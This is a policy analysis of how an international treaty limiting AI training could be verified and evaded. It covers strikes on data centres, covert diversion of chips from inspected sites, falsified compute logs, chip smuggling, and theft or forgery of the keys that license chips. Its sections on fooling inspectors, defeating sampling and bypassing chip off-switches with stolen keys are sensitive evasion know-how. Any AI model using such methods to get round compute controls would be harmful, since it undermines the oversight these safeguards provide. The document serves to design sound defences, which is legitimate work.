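The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates before dawn on 1 March, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). The strikes started fires and knocked out banking apps in the region. Attacks that month also damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amazon confirmed the strikes in early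 March. It described structural damage, lost power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, as quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

The later attacks in Bahrain are less certain. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports another drone strike there in April. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the first Bahrain attack to 30 April, which conflicts with the reports of damage in March. On 21 July Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the site. CNN also reported a missile attack and said satellite images showed extensive damage, but Amazon declined to comment, so the claim that the site was destroyed rests on Iranian state media. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise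 missiles* (Morales, 2026) reports that Amazon had moved its operations off the site in early April, so the July attack may have done its customers little harm.

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones, or only in Bahrain. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones, separate groups of data centres, so that a fault in one does not stop the others. Tangermann quotes Amazon's admission that the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand". Separate zones protect well against fires and power cuts, which seldom hit two at once, but an attacker can choose to hit them all. Most customers had recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible, and a host might recover a saved model in the same way.

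The damaged sites in both countries were still offline that week, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). That was six and a half months after the first strike on the Emirati sites. Amazon was replacing equipment and promised an update in the coming months.

These were general cloud sites serving banks, businesses and governments, not dedicated AI training centres, and no treaty inspectors monitored them. The attacks show that a few fairly cheap weapons can put a large data centre out of use for half a year, but they give only a rough idea of how long a seized AI site would stay shut. Amazon could move its customers elsewhere and had little reason to rebuild quickly in a war zone, while a government in the middle of a forbidden training run would have far more. The length of the outage also doesn't show how many chips the drones destroyed,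 because a site without power or a sound roof is unusable even if most of its machines still work.

After the July attack, Iran said it had struck Amazon for providing cloud services to American military intelligence. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had earlier published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By CNN's count, Iran and the United States have attacked at least five data centres between them. A declared site under the MIRI draft could still run existing AI models. If armed forces were among its users, an enemy in an unrelated war would have a military reason to bomb it, even if its owner kept to the limit on training.

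The Emirates responded by reconsidering how much to build in one place. The Straits Times reports that officials are revising plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which Iran's armed forces had threatened in an April video. According to people familiar with the plans, the first phase will continue with some added protection, but the rest will probably be data centres spread across the country. Officials are considering air defences and underground buildings, and might put facilities holding the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, says work is going ahead as planned.

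These changes would make an enemy's attack less damaging, but they would also make an enforcement strike harder and give inspectors more places to watch. A government can't easily protect a site against one kind of strike and leave it open to the other. After 2026, governments may be reluctant to accept an agreement to put their chips in a few exposed buildings.

### What inspectors lost in Iran

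The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 show that a strike can interrupt monitoring. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and American forces struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the bombing began. By the agency's measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had been checking the stock regularly until June.

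On the day of the first strikes, Iran's foreign minister told the agency that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which withdrew its remaining inspectors two days later. Some later returned to undamaged sites. But in November 2025 the agency reported that it still had no access to the bombed sites and had lost "continuity of knowledge", the inspectors' term for an unbroken record of where material is, about the uranium there. Inspectors could not say how much lay under the rubble and how much Iran had moved.

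The bombs caused only part of this. Iran had restricted inspections since 2021, and the agency had already lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. The damage did not force Iran's government to suspend cooperation, but the strikes gave it a motive and an excuse to do so. A government whose data centre had been bombed would have the same motive and excuse.

Chips would be easier to trace than uranium in some ways. They have serial numbers, and satellites and power records can reveal the large amount of electricity a big cluster uses. But a surviving chip, unlike the uranium, is ready to use. If 10,000 chips survived at a site of 100,000, they would fill about 1,250 servers weighing some 160 tonnes, which eight or nine lorries could carry. The host could then divide them among buildings too small for foreign intelligence to find, and inspectors who had known where every chip was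 before the strike could lose track of them.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a strike must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, or when someone verifies that the host has surrendered the chips or that they have been destroyed. Certification and verification both require people on the ground, and the host can keep them out. The attacker may also stop when it decides that the threat has passed, but it would have to rely on satellite images and spies. It might bomb more buildings on suspicion, or stop too early and leave the host with enough chips to start again.

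Inspectors have entered a bombed country before. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission oversaw the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. But Iraq had lost a ground war and accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire, and it still obstructed the inspectors for years. The inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq over this obstruction in December 1998, and they did not return for almost four years.

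## Covert diversion of chips or computing time from a declared site

A host that wants to train a forbidden model but fears sanctions or bombing may prefer to let inspectors stay and deceive them. Inspectors need different methods to detect chips being removed and chips being misused on site, because a camera at the loading dock can't detect a training run, and chips can go missing from a storage crate without a power meter registering it.

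The host could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in under two weeks with as few as 1,000 diverted H100s, which one lorry can carry.

### Keeping chips in the building

Inspectors would begin by counting the chips and comparing each serial number with the register. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips this way to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and may work together on one training run. A full count is tedious but feasible. If an inspector took ten seconds to scan the label on each eight-chip server, counting 100,000 chips would take about 35 hours.

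Labels are easy to copy, though. A host could take away a good server and leave a broken one with the same number on its lid. Software can read a serial number from the chip itself, but the host's engineers run that software. Inspectors could make substitution harder by having every chip do a short timed calculation at the same moment. A dead or much weaker chip would fail, and one good chip could not do two chips' calculations in the time allowed.

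Nuclear inspectors have long used seals, typically numbered loops of wire or optical fibre that nobody can open without leaving a trace. Seals suit chips that are in storage or switched off, but they are less useful on running servers because technicians have to open the racks for repairs. An inspector would have to attend each repair and fit a new seal.

Cameras can cover the aisles between visits. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest having a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras, placed so that the pictures reveal nothing about the computation. It matters who controls the cameras. Tavenner interviewed a researcher whose team had compared five ways to check where exported chips are. The team judged video inspections not secure enough, while in-person inspections met all its criteria.

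Joint monitoring of entrances has a good precedent. From 1988 to 2001, under a treaty banning a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked departing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But a single H100 fits in a rucksack, so monitors at a data centre would have to search bags as well as lorries. Even an imperfect search would slow diversion. A guard who carried out two chips a day would need 500 days to move 1,000, and a full count would reveal the shortage long before then.

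All these methods exist today, although no treaty has applied them to AI chips. Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips log when they were switched off, so inspectors can demand an explanation for each gap. This would require chips whose internal records the host can't rewrite.

### What a sample can catch

Inspectors cannot tell from a count whether the host has altered a chip's hardware or replaced it with a convincing dummy. They have to take chips out and examine them closely, which would be practical only for a random sample. If they examine a share p of the chips and the host has altered or replaced n of them, each of those n chips escapes the sample with probability 1 − p. All of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

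Aarne and Petrie use this formula for finished devices at a factory. If testers examine one device in 1,000 and an attacker has compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. (In a footnote, they describe the expression as the chance of sampling none, but that chance is 37 per cent.) The same arithmetic applies to a declared site with 100,000 chips.

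| Chips altered or replaced | Inspectors examine 0.1% (100 chips) | Inspectors examine 1% (1,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

A host that alters only 100 chips would probably escape one inspection at the lower rate. A hundred H100s could still exceed the draft's limit in about four months. Four monthly inspections at that rate would have a one-in-three chance of catching at least one altered chip. Examining 1 per cent of the chips each month would raise the chance to 98 per cent, but closely examining a thousand chips a month is a lot of work.

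These figures assume that the host can't predict the sample and that the examination always recognises an altered chip. If it recognised only half of the altered chips it examined, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 at the lower rate would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. A host with an hour's warning of which racks the inspectors had chosen could reduce the chance further by putting the genuine chips back.

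### The missing chips problem

If inspectors find that chips are missing, the host government can admit the loss but deny taking them. It can say that the chips broke down, burned in a fire or were stolen, and any of these might be true. The explanation doesn't have to convince everyone, because a single member who is unsure whether the host took the chips can stop the MIRI draft's Executive Council from acting.

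Chip failures offer the best cover for diversion because they are routine. If 4,000 of a site's 100,000 chips failed in a year and the host reported 5,000, it would have 1,000 working chips to divert, and a 5 per cent failure rate would not look suspicious. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so the host would have to hand over 5,000 dead chips rather than just list them. This is cheap and deals with most of the problem, but it doesn't help when a fire or theft leaves no chips to hand over.

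Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of this problem because they have to rely on measurements of material. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant, which separated plutonium from used fuel, had accounted for 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over 25 years, about 3 per cent of the total. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for some 25 bombs. The shortfall was mostly due to poor estimates and plutonium lost in waste, and nobody showed that any had gone to weapons. Chips can be counted exactly, so an honest host couldn't blame a shortage on measurement error. An agreement could therefore treat any unexplained shortage above a few dozen chips as a breach, whatever the cause.

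It could treat a refusal to show chips in the same way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for presuming that a party that won't cooperate has broken the rules. The presumption would sometimes punish a government that really had been robbed, but that seems tolerable, since the government is responsible for guarding the site.

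### Megaspeed and the smuggling of chips to China

The closest real case of missing chips involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with close ties to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the American government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found in them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

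On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators about an earlier visit to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, where some equipment was still in boxes. Nvidia's lawyer stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). One senator said this was in June 2025. Megaspeed still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

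More than a year after the American government first asked for records, outsiders still can't tell whether 50,000 chips went missing. Nvidia counted them, although it had sold the chips and would suffer if they turned out to be in China. Treaty inspectors would have less of a conflict of interest and could publish their totals. They would also need the right to open boxes, because a boxed chip draws no power and can be confirmed only by looking inside.

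Smuggling as a whole is much larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, though most of these allegations have not been proved in court and some of the chips may never have arrived. To allow for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of it is detected, a figure influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate based on the number of dealers selling banned chips in China gave a similar total.

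Nvidia's Jensen Huang spent years insisting there was no evidence of smuggling, according to Grunewald. But at the December hearing he said he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia will now require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

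None of these chips was under treaty inspection. They passed through chains of distributors and resellers, and usually nobody counted them again after the sale. The smuggling therefore shows that people can move large numbers of AI chips across borders and sell them, but it is weak evidence of how many would get past seals, cameras and a monthly count. The smugglers were also mostly private firms hiding from governments, whereas a host that diverted chips would have the help of its own customs service and police.

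### Undeclared work on declared chips

If the chips stay at the site, inspectors have to establish how the chips have been used. In one approach, which researchers call compute accounting, the operator logs every job. Inspectors check that the log is accurate and that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

Inspectors would need very precise accounting to enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 73 million chip-hours in a month. At the speed the draft assumes, a run at the limit needs only 280,000 of them, or 0.4 per cent. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the site's work, the remaining 1 per cent would still be enough for a run more than twice the limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder to hide, since it would take 38 per cent of the month's chip-hours, or 3 per cent of a year's.

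Power meters are the simplest instrument. A busy chip draws far more electricity than an idle one, so a meter on each rack would expose a host that trained a model on chips it had declared idle. Meters would be less useful against a host that replaced declared work with forbidden work, because total power use might hardly change. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations. Scher and Thiergart think identifying the type of work from power draw would be difficult against a determined state. It might become feasible if the host briefly let inspectors see its code to learn what each kind of job looks like on a meter.

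Network traffic is more informative because chips answering users' questions can work in small groups and exchange much less data than chips in a large training run. Inspectors could attach devices called taps to the cables and compare the traffic with the declared job. Baker and colleagues think taps could be fitted to existing chips, but nobody has yet shown how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

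A simpler option is to slow the links between chips, as the MIRI draft allows. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links would be enough for answering questions but not for training across groups. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. But a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months. Slow links would therefore protect well against very large runs, but enforcing the draft's limit would require much smaller groups.

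The most direct check is to repeat some of the work. The operator would keep the saved versions of the model from a declared training run, along with the data used in each interval between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, retrain from the saved model at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next saved model. If the host had invented 1 per cent of the intervals, repeating 300 of them would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. For a run divided into 10,000 intervals, that would require 3 per cent of the original computation.

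Repeating the work shows that the declared job is real, but not that the chips did nothing else. A host might say that a job took ten days when efficient code would have finished it in six, and use the other four for forbidden training. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how fast the job could have run, and engineers disagree about that even when nobody is cheating. The repeated results may also differ slightly from the originals, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small mismatches, which a host could try to use to hide cheating.

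Inspectors also need somewhere to repeat the work. The host won't want its models on foreign machines, and the inspectors can't trust the host's machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides have secured, but none exists. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an unsolved problem, along with developing suitable sensors and tests for data designed to fool a re-run. They expect a host to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on these problems.

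Baker and colleagues also focus on larger violations than the smallest ones the MIRI draft forbids. They consider thousands of chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. So their research may not be enough to enforce a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, even if it succeeds.

### Guards, electricity and staff

Some of these checks are weaker than they appear because the host controls the site. Its guards could open a side door while inspectors watch the main gate. Its technicians replace parts every day, so they have a reason to carry hardware around. The electricity company could arrange a blackout that stops the cameras. Each event would look ordinary, and governments would soon lose patience with their own inspectors if they protested at every power cut.

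Inspectors can counter most of these tricks if they plan for them. Cameras can have batteries, and inspectors can recount the chips in a hall whenever the footage stops. They can install their own meters inside the building instead of relying on the electricity company's figures. Designers can give a site few exits. These precautions work well against the removal of 10,000 chips, which would take several lorries and leave many empty racks, but less well against the slow loss of a few hundred, especially if the host can report the missing chips as broken.

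The host's control of the country does more to help it hide the chips once they have left the declared site. A thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, need roughly 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might already have. Wasil and colleagues note that a host could hide a data centre inside a power station, where its power use would be hard to distinguish from the station's own, or bury it and pump the heat into a large body of water.

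A few administrators could run undeclared work without moving any chips, and could falsify the log without the guards knowing. Inspectors would still find the right number of chips, all with intact seals. For this kind of diversion, the host's influence over its staff is therefore more dangerous than its control of the gates, and inspectors who judge a site by its physical security are likely to underestimate that influence.

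### Informants and intelligence agencies

A host needs accomplices to carry out a diversion, and they are also the people most likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower schemes and staff interviews as the checks closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. If each accomplice independently has a 2 per cent chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one informs that year is 64 per cent with 50 accomplices and 18 per cent with 10. Moving chips to a second site should be easier to expose than falsifying a log, because it takes drivers, guards and builders.

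Real accomplices are not independent, since a government can choose them for loyalty and threaten their families. Where threats are weaker, money may encourage people to inform. Wasil and colleagues cite an American scheme that pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. An engineer in a police state might be killed before collecting such a reward. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, so that nobody has to risk making the first contact.

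Intelligence agencies can bribe officials, follow shipments or watch for AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing, all without the host's permission. American investigators have hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments that they suspected were bound for China, according to a Reuters report that Fortune (2025) summarised. Tracking works better on new chips passing through foreign ports than on chips driven between the host's own buildings.

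Public records can also reveal signs of diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Grunewald notes that a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. But Juniewicz published the trade comparison in September 2026, months after the period it covers. A forbidden training run might need only a few weeks, so it could finish before such evidence appears.

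An intelligence agency that finds a hidden site may not tell the inspectors. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspected reactor that Israel discovered in Syria as a case of intelligence supporting the IAEA. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, but the United States did not brief the IAEA until the following April. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

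## Theft or forgery of the keys that license chips

A host that hid chips from inspectors would gain little if the chips stopped working without a valid operating licence. However, the host could make its own licences if it stole the signing key that produces them. The key's owner may not notice the theft, because copying a key leaves the original in place. The host could also forge licences without stealing the key if it found a flaw in the mathematics behind the signatures.

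### How a signature works

An authoriser, which could be a manufacturer, a regulator or a group of governments, generates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the signing key, secret and builds the other, the public key, into the chips. To issue a licence, it puts the licence's text and the signing key through a formula that gives a third number, the signature. The chip uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single character. Nobody can make signatures with the public key, and working out the signing key from it should take even the largest computers an impractically long time.

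A valid signature proves only that someone used the signing key. A thief's licence would pass the same check as the regulator's.

An on-chip regime would use three main kinds of signing key, and the damage from a theft depends heavily on which kind the thief gets.

| Key | Usual holder | What a thief could do | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-signing key | The authoriser | Issue unlimited licences | All chips with the matching public key |
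| Firmware-signing key | The manufacturer | Make altered firmware that chips accept as genuine | All chips that trust the key, once someone installs the firmware |
| Attestation key | The chip itself | Make false statements in that chip's name | One |

A stolen licence-signing key is most useful to someone who already has chips. A government with 100,000 licensed chips could use it the same day, while a criminal gang without a data centre could only sell it.

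The harm from a stolen firmware-signing key depends on what the firmware controls. If the firmware checks the licence, the thief can sign a version that omits the check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate processor to each AI chip to enforce rules that a quorum of states could set. The processor would block the chip unless its owner regularly installed firmware updates, perhaps every three months. Compulsory updates would let the states fix faults and change the rules quickly, but they would also let anyone who can sign an update rewrite the rules or send out a faulty version that stops other people's chips.

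With a stolen attestation key, a host could report that a chip was idle in a declared building when it was somewhere else. Hiding the absence of 1,000 chips would take 1,000 keys, and Petrie and colleagues want each chip to erase its key if anyone tampers with its enclosure. A thief could do more by breaking into the manufacturer and stealing the key it uses to sign certificates. Outsiders trust a chip's attestation key because the manufacturer has signed a certificate for it, so the thief could certify any number of nonexistent chips.

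### Petrie's off-switch

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a licensing circuit, called a security block, that designers would repeat thousands of times across a chip. Each block controls an essential part of the chip, such as some of the circuitry for addition or a switch that routes data.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
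2. The block generates a fresh random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and the number, then adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

The system relies on licences running out because the owner could block a stop signal by disconnecting the chip.

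The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence twice. It has 128 binary digits, so a block is very unlikely to repeat one that the authoriser has already approved. Petrie imagines a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, and puts the chance of a match at about 1 in 10^25. (Those inputs give 3.65 trillion past licences, not the 36 trillion in the paper, so the chance is really ten times smaller.)

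The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate a whole block needs roughly 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker working on the chip itself would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

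The main design stores no secrets on the chip, so taking the chip apart would not help an attacker forge a licence. Someone who read every transistor would find the public key, which can only check signatures. But the design depends on the authoriser's signing key staying secret. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a thief who had that key could "completely bypass the off-switch mechanism", even on a chip with thousands of off-switch blocks.

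The basic licence allows a certain amount of computing for any purpose. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, a one-day licence for 100,000 H100s would allow more than eight times the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Petrie suggests that later versions might authorise only particular models or jobs. Until then, a government could use honestly issued licences for forbidden training, and inspectors or some other check would have to detect this.

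### Guarding the authoriser's key

A regulator would normally keep its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened computer that signs messages internally and is designed never to release the key. This protects well against copying, but an intruder who can send the module requests and get signatures back may not need a copy. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates confirming the identity of websites, kept its keys in such modules. In 2011 an intruder took over the servers connected to them and issued at least 531 false certificates, according to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated for the Dutch government. Someone then used one of the certificates to spy on Gmail users in Iran.

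Petrie's design would produce so many licence requests that they would be hard to police. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Designers could cut this a thousandfold by letting one licence cover a whole chip, but software would still have to approve the requests. The signing machines would also need some link to the outside world. An intruder who altered the list of approved chips could get genuine licences for forbidden chips without access to the key.

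A quorum makes both kinds of attack harder, but each extra signature required for a licence means another holder could stop the chips by refusing to sign or losing its key. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year and, separately, a 5 per cent chance of becoming unable or unwilling to sign.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that licences stop |
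|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why requiring signatures from some of the key holders works better than requiring them from all. A treaty that needed both American and Chinese signatures would let either country switch off the other's chips. That risk of denial might deter both governments from joining.

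The table also assumes that thefts are independent. They would not be if all five holders bought the same model of HSM and a thief found a flaw in it, or if one laboratory generated all the keys and an employee kept copies. Each holder can avoid the second problem by generating its own key on its own premises.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, already uses a quorum to protect the master key for verifying the address system. It keeps the key in HSMs at two sites, and at least three of the seven officers assigned to a site must take part before anyone can use it. They normally do this about four times a year, to approve the working keys that handle daily signing. No theft of the master key has come to light since it went into use in 2010. A chip regime could copy this arrangement and keep its master key offline, so that an intruder in the daily signing system would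 get only a working key that soon expired. But each security block would then need a trustworthy clock or counter to recognise an expired key, and Petrie's basic block has no clock.

Petrie also recommends a different signing key for each batch of chips. If a manufacturer divided a million chips into 20 batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them, which is still enough H100s to pass the draft's limit in under six hours. If every large site also had to mix chips from all the batches, one key would unlock only about 5,000 chips at a site of 100,000. Those chips would need nearly eight months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which the full site could finish in twelve days. These measures only help if the authoriser stores the 20 keys separately, so that one theft can't take them all.

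Short licences are the least useful safeguard against theft of the key, because the thief can keep signing new ones. They help when the authoriser still controls the key and wants to cut off a host that has seized a site. But if a licence lasted one day, a two-day failure of the signing service would stop every chip in the regime. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying disks as a backup.

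If an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing key, all the chips would be permanently disabled once their licences ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and MSI

Large technology companies have lost important signing keys. In 2023 hackers whom the American government links to China used a Microsoft key to forge the login tokens that give people access to their email. The American government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that they had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary. The break-ins began in mid-May. The State Department noticed them on 15 June because it had paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert to search them. Microsoft replaced the key within two weeks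 of the department's warning.

The board's report, published in April 2024, found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021, so the hackers may have had it for years before anyone noticed. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open government and business accounts too. Giving each batch of chips its own key would likewise not contain a theft if the chips accepted keys meant for other batches.

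Nvidia learned on 23 February 2022 that intruders had entered its network, and later confirmed that they had taken employee credentials and company information. The files they leaked included two keys for signing Windows drivers, the programs through which a computer controls its graphics chip. The keys' certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and within days researchers found malicious software carrying Nvidia's signature. Microsoft could block such software with updates. The theft became public quickly because the thieves wanted publicity and made demands of Nvidia, whereas a government that stole a licence-signing key would keep the theft secret.

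In the third case, the Taiwanese computer maker MSI disclosed a cyberattack in April 2023. A criminal gang demanded a ransom and then published the stolen files. The security firm Binarly reported in May that the files included firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard is an Intel feature that checks a computer's firmware as it starts. MSI told customers to get updates only from its official website. It could not change the Boot Guard keys on computers it had already sold, because the factory had permanently burned a fingerprint of the public key into each machine.

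None of these keys licensed AI chips, and all three companies had ordinary commercial reasons to balance security against convenience. The parties to a treaty would presumably guard their keys better, but they would also attract more capable thieves. The public hears about stolen keys far more often than about keys that stayed safe, so these cases can't show how often keys are stolen. They are better evidence of how thefts are discovered and repaired. Microsoft could change its own servers centrally, but MSI's customers had computers at home with the old key built in, and AI chips with a hardwired public key would present the same problem.

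### Public keys fixed in silicon

Petrie's blocks store the public key in the pattern of the circuit itself, so nobody can substitute a different key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. But this also means no update can replace the public key if a thief steals the matching signing key. Even if the authoriser stops issuing licences, every chip with that public key will accept the thief's licences for as long as the chip works.

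Designers could put several public keys on each chip and let the authoriser send an instruction that retires one by blowing a fuse. After a theft, honest owners would pass the instruction to their chips, since they would need licences signed with the next key, and could then return to normal. But an owner who had the stolen key would withhold the instruction, because forged licences would keep the chips running.

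Storing the public key in rewritable memory does not solve this either. The owner could again refuse the update, and the chip would need another key to decide whose updates to accept. A thief who stole that key could install their own public key.

Requiring a quorum to sign helps against key theft if the authorisers learn of the theft early. Cryptographers can divide one signing key into shares so that, say, any three of five holders can sign together without ever assembling the whole key. If a thief takes one or two shares, the holders can generate a new set for the same public key and destroy the old ones. The stolen shares are then worthless, and the chips don't need to change. This no longer works once a thief has three shares from the same set.

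Even replacing a public key in software can be slow. ICANN planned to change its master key in October 2017 but postponed the change by a year after finding that many servers still trusted only the old key, even though their owners had no reason to resist the change.

### Governments and key holders

If the holder of a signing key is on a government's territory, the government can get the key more easily by sending police or a court order than by hacking. Like seizing a data centre, seizing a key relies on the host government's power over people and buildings. But it involves only a few officials and one office, and a court can order the holder to keep the seizure secret.

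American courts have ordered companies both to hand over a key and to use one. In 2013 a court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted-email company, to surrender the private key that protected its customers' traffic. The owner first supplied it on paper in tiny type, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He did, then closed the company, and at first could not tell customers why. In 2016 another court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone by writing software that the phone would run only if Apple signed it. Apple refused, and the government withdrew the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government could have compelled Apple to sign.

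Quorums protect against government coercion only if the key holders answer to different governments. If five regulators in five American cities held the keys, a burglar would have to break into several offices, but a single American court could compel all five. Both of ICANN's sites are in the United States, which may be acceptable for internet addresses but would be hard for China to accept in a treaty on AI. A better arrangement would give no country or group of close allies enough keys to sign alone. A holder could also set its HSM to erase the key if soldiers entered the building, as long as enough holders remained elsewhere to keep licensing chips.

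Firmware-signing keys are harder to share this way, because each manufacturer now controls its own. The US government could try to order Nvidia, an American company, to sign firmware that freed American chips from the limit. Requiring a quorum to issue licences would not prevent this if the firmware could skip the licence check. This is a strong reason to put the check in hardwired circuits, as Petrie does, or to require foreign signatures on firmware too. Chip companies would probably resist the second option, since foreign governments could then delay routine repairs to their products.

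### Forgery through a flaw in the mathematics

All these precautions protect the signing key from being stolen or borrowed, but they would do little against someone who could calculate it from the public key, which anyone with a chip can find. Such an attacker would leave no trace in the authoriser's building. If all members of a quorum used the same kind of signature, the attacker would have to solve the same problem several times, and separate batch keys would require solving it more times still, but the extra work may not stop them.

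The security of cryptography in general became a more pressing concern in December 2026, although the public does not know which systems are at risk. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's announcement, which said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

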